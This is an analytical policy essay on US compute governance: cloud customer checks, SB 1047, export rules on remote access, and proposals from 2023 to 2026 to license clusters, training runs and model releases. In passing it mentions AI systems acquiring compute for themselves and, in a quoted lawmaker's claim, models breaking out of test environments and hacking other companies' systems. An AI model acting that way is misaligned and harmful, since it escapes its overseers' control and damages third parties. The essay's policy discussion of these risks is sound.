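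Above the threshold, providers would gather information about customers, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. They would also have to refuse customers the government considered dangerous. Egan and Heim wanted this for domestic reasons as well as for export controls. Officials could find out who was working at the frontier, check whether companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments, and have a point at which to apply later safety rules. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a customer was a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to obtain computing power for itself.

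Their later paper, with Heim as lead author, proposed a larger role for cloud companies. Besides protecting models from theft and keeping records, providers could verify what customers were doing and refuse service to those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

Without reading a customer's code or data, a provider can measure how much compute a job has used, and patterns in how the job uses the hardware will probably show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. The provider can't tell from this information what data the customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Checking these things without exposing trade secrets would need further research. For now, a provider could verify that a developer had crossed a compute threshold but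 not that its model was safe.

California came closest to making such duties law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, mainly regulated developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million, the operator had to:

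- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

The bill made no distinction between American and foreign customers. But its test, "enough computing power to train" a covered model, was vague, because even a small cluster can train one given enough time. A customer renting a tenth of a threshold-size cluster would need about ten months to reach 10^26 operations, and the bill did not say when the operator had to start asking questions.

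Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism applies to compute thresholds in general, and he did not object specifically to the customer checks.

Customer checks add least when the developer and the cloud company are the same, as with Google. Several other leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use as if the company were its own customer. This would formally close the loophole, but the government would then rely on the company's report about itself, as under the Defense Production Act proposal. The case for customer checks is therefore strongest when a developer unknown to the government rents from a provider with no stake in its success.

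### Privacy, cost and foreign competition

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the BIS proposal. It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies, internet users who value privacy and ultimately national security. Its privacy argument is strong because the rule had no minimum size and defined cloud services broadly enough to include free trials and proxy services, which pass a user's internet traffic through another computer. A foreign activist who rented a proxy server from an American company to get around censorship would have had to supply an address and payment details.

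Egan and Heim reply that providers already have the usage data and need to examine only the largest customers. This is a good defence of their own scheme, but it does little to justify the BIS rule. A company spending $140 million on computing power can hardly expect to remain anonymous to its supplier, but the BIS rule also covers people renting small servers, who often can.

Most commenters on the 2021 notice expected substantial costs. They told the Commerce Department that providers normally collected an email address and a payment method but otherwise had no common practice. BIS responded by letting providers design their own programs, allowing resellers to adopt their supplier's program and planning to give companies about a year to comply. A high compute threshold would have reduced costs far more, because few of a provider's customers can pay for a frontier training run.

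Some commenters also thought that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the rule's aim but argued that its flaws would make it ineffective. Evasion seems a serious problem for stopping hackers, since an attacker may need only a cheap server and someone else's credit card. A frontier training run is much harder to hide behind a false identity, because the customer must pay for months of service and negotiate for thousands of chips. The check on beneficial owners still matters, because a government-backed company could set up a convincing front.

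Customers might also move to foreign clouds. Commenters warned of this in 2021, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting similar rules. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in the BIS proposal despite their limits, but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

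Later events support their caution. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, describes the growth of data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East that rent advanced American chips to customers in countries such as China. A Chinese developer that disliked American reporting rules could have used those data centres instead. The argument is weaker for domestic developers. An American company with nothing to hide would gain little by moving its training abroad to avoid identifying itself, though it might move if the checks led to stricter rules.

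### Splitting a training run

A developer could also split a training run so that no provider sees all of it. It could train a model with one provider for 6 × 10^25 operations, save the weights, and continue with another provider for the same amount. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither provider would see a run above 10^26. Using one provider at a time would also avoid the slowdown of training across two at once without fast links between them.

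Egan and Heim say that providers would have to work with each other and with the government to stop developers from avoiding detection by splitting their computing among providers. They ask for guidance on competition law, since rival companies may hesitate to share information about their customers. Sending the information to the government would be simpler. If every provider reported customers that used more than 10^25 operations, officials could add up the totals, and a developer would need at least ten providers to reach 10^26 without being reported. However, the lower threshold would cover more customers, and officials would still need to recognise when two differently named companies were the same developer.

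Disguised work is harder to detect. A customer might make training look like ordinary use of a finished model, and Heim and colleagues list detecting such disguises reliably as an unsolved problem.

### What survives in late 2026

BIS does not appear to have finalised the January 2024 proposal or formally withdrawn it. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued himself and which appears to remain in force. BIS could therefore still finalise the identity checks and special measures for foreign customers. It would need a new legal basis for the training reports, and probably for the duties on foreign resellers, because those came from the revoked order.

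A June 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar also suggests that the proposal is dormant. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This is much weaker than the mandatory reporting BIS proposed in 2024.

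The Remote Access Security Act has got further. It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of controlled items, such as advanced chips, when it considers this necessary for national security. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (eeNews Europe), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). Senator McCormick's office (2025) had announced a Senate version the month before. At the end of July the Senate had not voted, and Freshfields thought Congress might attach the measure to the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

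The bill does not require licences or identity checks. It leaves BIS to decide which chips, customers and uses to control, though its wording could limit those choices. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

BIS acted on data centres abroad without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule makes a chip export licence depend on whom the data centre will serve, though lawyers dispute how far present law lets BIS control remote access itself. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The data centres therefore have to know where their customers and their customers' parent companies are headquartered.

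The November rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its target as data centres "in third countries", and chips that stay in Texas are not exported. A Shanghai company could therefore face fewer obstacles renting chips in Texas than in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap, because it covers access from anywhere other than the chips' location. American cloud companies would then have to find out which customers were foreign, so Americans would again have to identify themselves even though the law targets foreigners.

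## The case for licensing large clusters and frontier models

Quarterly reports and customer checks would not let an official stop the Texan company's training run. Advocates of licensing think some training runs and releases are so dangerous that a developer should need permission first. They add that such a rule would be easiest to enforce at large clusters, which are expensive and hard to hide.

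### Why permission should come first

American law deals with many dangerous products after the harm, through lawsuits and fines. This works badly when one mistake could do more damage than the company could pay for. If a model helped a terrorist start an epidemic that cost $5 trillion, a developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt, and other people would still bear nine tenths of the loss. Its owners therefore have less reason to be careful than the public would like. Some mistakes also can't be undone. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

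*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares frontier models to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. The comparison is imperfect because physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can say in advance what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. Advocates would answer that this uncertainty is a reason to let officials examine models before the public gets access.

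Licensing would matter less if developers reliably held back dangerous models themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Twenty organisations made a similar complaint in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, and a licence is one way to enforce such standards.

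Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Willingness is hard to rely on when companies compete, because one that spends another month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a licence would make both wait.

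Officials may also know things that developers don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. An official with the right clearance might recognise that a model's answer solves a hard step in making a weapon, even if the developer does not.

The practical argument for starting with clusters is that they are harder to hide than model weights. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with its servers and cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Its owner needs a large building, a grid connection and chips from one of very few suppliers, and an inspector can count the servers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, by contrast, fit on a single hard drive, and inspectors can't search every office for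 one.

### Cluster, training run or release

A government could require a license to own a cluster, to start a training run or to release a model. Each requirement would give the regulator different information and a chance to refuse at a different stage.

Under cluster licensing, the Texan company would apply for a licence before taking delivery of its chips. It would have to disclose who owned it, where the chips would go, how it would guard them and perhaps how it could shut them down in an emergency. If the regulator refused, for example because the company had hidden a foreign owner, the supplier could not legally ship the chips. Enforcement would rely heavily on fining suppliers, and the regulator could also order the owner of an unlicensed cluster to disconnect it. However, the regulator would mostly be judging the owner, because there would be no model to examine yet and the same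 machines could train a chatbot, forecast the weather or run a finished model for customers.

A company would apply for a training-run licence later, once it had the chips and a training plan. In its application, it would estimate the number of operations, describe the tests it would run, and state which results would make it stop. The regulator could approve the run on conditions, such as a pause for testing whenever the total compute doubled. If the regulator refused, the company could still use its chips for something else. If it trained the model anyway, it could face a fine, and its executives could face prison.

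Deciding what counts as one run is difficult. A developer might stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, release the model and resume training a year later. The law would have to apply to the total training a model receives over its lifetime, and the regulator would need usage records to check that total.

A release licence would let officials test an actual model. The developer would submit its test results and a description of its safeguards, and the regulator or an approved outside tester would run further tests. The regulator could then allow the release, refuse it or limit it, for example to vetted customers. After a refusal, the developer could improve its safeguards and reapply. A developer that released a model without permission might be fined for each day the model stayed available.

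By that time, though, the weights exist and someone could steal them. The developer could also use the model internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research, unless the law treated internal use as a release. A model might also gain new abilities after approval when someone connects it to new tools, since AI systems now combine several models with other software (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

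Under the 2023 executive order's thresholds, the choice of what to license determines whether and when the Texan company needs a licence. A cluster licence at 10^20 operations per second would not apply, because the company's 16,000 H200s reach only a sixth of that speed. A training-run licence at 10^26 operations would apply before its six-month run began. A release licence would apply at least six months later, or not at all if the company never released the model. For a cluster licence to cover the company, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 10^19 operations per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which would also cover many more owners.

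### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI, a leading developer, openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In May that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing framework four months later.

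| Proposal | Trigger | Agency | What needs permission | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Capability, by example: "sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition | New independent body | Developing such a model | Enforcement by the new body, possibly alongside state attorneys general, and private lawsuits |
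| Gladstone AI plan (March 2024) | Training compute | New agency | Training and deploying models above one threshold; training above a higher threshold would be illegal | Possible criminal penalties |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (April 2024) | Level of concern, based at first largely on training compute | New agency | Training and deploying high-concern models | Civil and criminal penalties, and emergency powers |
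| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Training compute, initially 10^26 operations in its sponsors' earlier outline, and type of model | New office in the Commerce Department | Deploying a model | The office could block deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Deploying a model, on condition of taking part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day |

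The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a one-page outline, tied licences to risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, but did not specify how a regulator would identify a "sophisticated" model. The three 2024 proposals used training compute as the criterion, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy, wrote its plan for the State Department, which did not adopt it. The plan's example of an upper threshold was just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Public estimates put both models below 10^26 operations, so the Texan company's run might well have been illegal, with no licence available. A later bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which is much less precise than a compute threshold, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders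 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The Center for AI Policy tried to limit the reach of its model bill. Developers of products such as weather forecasting or fraud detection software could get an exemption through a fast-track form. The bill required reports on large holdings of AI chips, but permits only for AI models.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, from Mitt Romney and four other senators, also would not have required licences for clusters. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of AI hardware would have had to check their customers and report large purchases. These checks and reports would have covered the Texan company even though it owns its chips. The sponsors had described the licence in an outline in April 2024. A developer would notify the government before training a model but need permission only to release it. Officials would review only its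 safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, so they could not refuse a model because of its politics.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill resembles a release licence but is weaker, because a developer that cooperated with its testing program could fail every test and still deploy its model. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an Energy Department program, due within 90 days, that would offer standardised and classified testing. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, potentially including the model weights. The bill might have led to a licence later, because the U.S. Senate text required the department to draft a plan for permanent oversight that recommended "licensing requirements" and outlined ways to monitor AI hardware.

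In its summary of the bill, the security software company ObjectSecurity highlights the penalty of at least $1 million a day. That minimum would be a proportionally heavier burden on smaller developers. At $2 per chip-hour, the Texan company's chips cost about $770,000 a day to rent, so the minimum fine would exceed its computing bill. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $4.8 million a day, the same fine would add about a fifth. A rich company might pay that to keep a profitable model on the market, unless it feared a much larger fine.

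Congress passed none of these proposals.

### The bills on the table in December 2026

Three newer, stronger proposals reached Congress or the public at the end of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who tests a model and what happens if the government does nothing.

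Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full release licence, which a developer would need before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organisations" would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's own reviews. Schiff's September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had argued that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

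The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026) dates the draft to 2 December. The evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, which addresses a major weakness of an ordinary release licence, that it applies only at release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this is closer to a veto than a licence, because a developer would have to meet the standards but would not have to wait for approval. The sponsors also want civil penalties, and the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

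The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". No other proposal discussed here includes this power. Training compute is an obvious input. The earlier bills used compute only to determine who had to follow the rules, but this draft could let the government limit its use directly.

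Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest one form such a limit could take. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The government would then cap the share spent on capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent while the company uses more of its chips to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. Officials would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

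The SAFE AI Act could not impose such a cap that soon. Hashim and colleagues consider its timetable its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, so they would start in mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers rather than models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July 2026. It required large developers to publish a safety framework and the largest to hire a licensed verifier. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the main rules. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control. In an emergency, the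 Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this approach by arguing that technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. A verifier could instead judge whether a company's framework is adequate for the models it is currently building. Trahan's revised bill is still the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

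#### What brings a developer under each bill

The July version of the FRONTIER Act used both compute and spending to determine coverage. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) puts the Act's threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations and says the regulator could adjust it. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the Act tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments".

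The bill grew out of a June 2026 draft that used revenue to decide which developers to cover. The draft applied to those with annual revenue over $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and placed heavier duties on those with over $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Spending is a better test than revenue. The start-up Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, without selling a product, so a revenue test would have missed it however many chips it used.

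It is less clear which developers the other two would cover. Their sponsors refer to "frontier" or "most advanced" AI, and Hashim and colleagues give no threshold in operations or dollars for either. The SAFE AI Act's power to block a model depends on capability, since the Secretary would have to find the model unacceptably dangerous. A compute threshold could still determine which models the evaluators examine.

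All three bills will lapse unless they are enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Senate negotiators have also worked on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Unlike the other three, that draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

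### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

Licensing is less of a burden for an established company than for a challenger. The established company already has lawyers, a safety team and perhaps federal evaluators in its offices, while a newcomer has to learn the process and persuade officials it hasn't worked with before. If approval is slow, customers may stay with the models they already have.

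Advocates reply that high thresholds keep small companies out of the system. Franklin made this argument for the FRONTIER Act, saying the Act would cover only a handful of companies. The argument is convincing for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but less so for those that want to compete at the frontier, because they would need their first licence just as they became serious rivals.

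As with reporting, a fixed compute threshold could bring in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the Texan company's $140 million run would cost about $35 million after four years. A threshold based on spending would avoid part of this problem, because cheaper chips alone would not bring a developer under the law.

The cost of the chips is already a far greater barrier to entry than a well-run licensing process would be. Licensing would seriously entrench existing companies if the regulator limited the number of licenses or set conditions that only those companies could meet.

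### Whether companies would capture the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. This is more likely in AI because the companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and officials may hope to work for them later. OpenAI's early support for licensing made some critics suspect that leading developers wanted rules that would keep competitors out.

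A more recent case suggests that companies may prefer weak rules. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements also met some resistance from the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A captured licensing system might therefore approve almost everything while giving the public the impression that it had checked what it approved.

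The proposals include some protections against industry influence. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the developers.

That last provision addresses a weakness, because a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators fit this view. They would not depend on the developer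 for their fees, though working in its offices every day may still make them sympathetic to the company.

But government testing needs money. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The Texan company would pay more than that to rent the chips for one training run.

### Delay

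If a regulator took 90 days to decide on a training run and the Texan company's chips stood idle, the wait would cost about $69 million, or $432 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips. In practice, a company would use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, so the lost time would probably hurt it more than the lost money. A model only three months ahead of its competitors could lose that lead during the review.

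Advocates can propose two ways to shorten the wait for a licence. Evaluators working inside the company can start testing before training ends, and the law can set a deadline for the decision. But Congress would then have to specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If the licence is granted automatically, an understaffed agency will let models through untested. If it is refused automatically, a developer could lose months through no fault of its own.

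Some advocates want frontier development to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying or theft. For anyone who doesn't want a slowdown, a long delay is only a drawback, and the best licence is one officials can decide on quickly.

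### Models that anyone can download

A regulator can correct a mistake about a model that runs on its developer's servers. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

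None of this works once people have downloaded the weights onto their own machines. A regulator that could never reverse its decision would probably refuse in doubtful cases, so a release licence might become a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. Researchers and small companies that can't afford to train such models would then lose the chance to study and adapt them.

The Romney group's 2024 outline tried to avoid a general ban by offering different licences for different levels of risk. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Gladstone AI went further and wanted the government to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

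Foreign developers are a harder problem, because an American licence can't stop a company in China from publishing its own weights. Refusing an American release may therefore only delay public access to a dangerous capability, though the delay could still be useful. If a comparable foreign model appeared six months later, software companies would have had that time to fix the flaws the American model had found. The same delay would help much less against a biological threat if a vaccine took years to develop.

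## The case against federal duties on domestic developers, and the 2025 reversal

Opponents of federal duties think the case for every rule on domestic developers is weaker because no American licence can bind a developer in China. They argue that if Washington slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, the same dangerous models will still appear, but from companies the United States can't regulate. The federal government adopted this view as policy in 2025.

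### Rivals who would not have to wait

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, saying it "hinders AI Innovation". In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Sam Altman, who had called for licensing in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

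Opponents worry about even small delays because they expect a lead in AI to compound. The company with the best model attracts the most customers and spends the revenue on chips for its next model. Foreign companies also build products on whichever model is available and may not switch later. If those models are Chinese, American safety rules will cover a smaller share of the world's AI.

Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm added a historical argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024. They contrasted Biden's order with the Clinton administration's hands-off approach to the internet, which they credited with much of the prosperity that followed. But the Clinton administration also restricted exports of strong encryption for years. American software companies complained that the restrictions sent customers to foreign competitors, which supports Cruz and Gramm's general point,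 though the industry still grew very quickly.

The competition argument is stronger against licences than against quarterly reports, because a company might have to wait for a licence. Reporting could slow a company only by taking up employees' time or by discouraging investors who expect stricter rules later.

### Guesses written into law

Officials have to choose a threshold before they know which models will be dangerous. Opponents say that a threshold is hard to remove once lawyers and compliance departments have organised their work around it. It may also burden companies that nobody meant to regulate.

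Open-source developers had particular reason to worry, because they can't control who uses a model after publishing it. In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors and founders wrote to President Biden that his order defined a "dual-use foundation model" too broadly. They feared the definition would subject small companies and open-source projects to duties designed for the largest companies.

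Although the definition started at "tens of billions" of parameters, which some small companies could reach, the interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was much higher. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model popular with start-ups at the time, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version and took about 8 × 10^23 operations to train, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. A start-up adapting it would have had nothing to report unless the government lowered the threshold or the start-up did an enormous amount of further training.

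In Paris, Vance warned about regulatory capture. He said that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This objection is stronger against a licence than against a reporting requirement that covers only companies training on an enormous scale.

### Powers meant for war and foreign threats

In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" about Biden's order. Part of the complaint was that the president had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to demand safety information about products that companies mostly sell to civilians. Whether the statute allows this is a legal dispute, but one can also object to the practice as policy.

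National-security powers let a president act quickly and keep information secret. This helps in a war but is a drawback in ordinary product regulation, where companies need stable rules and the public needs to see whether officials apply them fairly. A duty that one president creates by order can also disappear when the next takes office, as this one did after less than fifteen months.

Someone who holds this view objects to the president using powers meant for emergencies and defence to create a permanent system of product regulation, but could still support a reporting law passed by Congress.

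### Two executive orders in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, along with dozens of other orders, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The revoking order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), opens with general complaints about the previous administration, starting with its diversity programmes. In March, Trump notified Congress of the revocation in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The letter cites the emergency-powers statutes, probably because Biden had relied on one of them for the duties on cloud companies.

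The revocation ended the instructions for the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and cloud companies, along with the interim thresholds. It did not repeal any regulation, because BIS had never finalized one.

Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed on 23 January. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order put no new duties on developers, and it left it to each agency to cancel the earlier measures.

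Neither order removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published on 15 January, five days before Biden left office. The rule didn't depend on the revoked order because BIS had issued it under the export control statute.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The Diffusion Rule was the nearest BIS came to a binding, compute-based limit on what American AI companies could do. It let them build as much as they liked at home but restricted how much of their computing power they could place abroad. It divided the world into three groups:

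| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | None |
| Most other countries | Poland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

The exceptions to the country caps were large. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with the United States could double its country's cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could obtain its own allowance of up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. This allowance was separate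 from the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

If a Polish company without that status had placed the order of 16,000 H200s from the earlier example, the order would have used up almost a third of Poland's basic cap.

American cloud companies could apply for a broader authorisation to build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least half of their total computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with chips equivalent to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in a middle-group country such as India.

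These limits would not have forced companies to move much at first. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) cites industry data showing that more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and over three quarters was in the United States and its close allies. The conditions for authorisation were more demanding, and Harithas counts 19, covering everything from staff vetting to the disposal of old chips. Authorised companies also had to notify the government when they trained an advanced model, so the rule contained a reporting duty of its own.

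The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence, with some exceptions, to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. After completing its six-month run, the Texan company could have used its model freely at home, but would have needed a licence or an exception to put a copy in a Polish data centre. Because published weights were exempt, Harithas thought the rule might encourage companies in the middle group to publish their models, and so strengthen an open-source movement in which Chinese developers were already prominent.

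One provision affected cloud companies' business inside the United States. A provider that helped a foreign-owned customer train a model above the threshold had to treat the work as a warning sign that the weights might leave the country, and check whether the customer would need a licence to export them.

Critics could cite the caps as an example of a guess that would become outdated. BIS set them in units of processing performance, so they would allow each country fewer chips with each new, more powerful generation. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s would become about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. BIS said a three-year schedule would give companies predictability, and it declined to set allocations for later years because the technology was changing. But the allowance would have become less useful every year to countries that had planned large data centres. Harithas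 warned that these countries might gradually move away from American technology, even if they did not turn to China.

### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The rule would have limited Nvidia's foreign sales, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that the company had opposed it from the start.

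The announcement did not repeal the rule, because BIS could do that only by publishing another rule that deleted the text from the regulations. In the meantime, the department had only told its staff not to enforce it. If an American supplier had shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish company that summer, the regulations would still have required a licence, but officials had promised not to penalise the supplier for going without one. Later officials could have withdrawn that promise.

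The department's wording added to the confusion, because one version of its press release said it had "announced" a rescission and another said "initiated". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the department should have submitted the decision to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a year after the announcement, concluded that the planned repeal was only a first step and did not have to go to Congress yet, but that the refusal to enforce was already a final decision that changed companies' obligations. The refusal therefore counted as a rule, and the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

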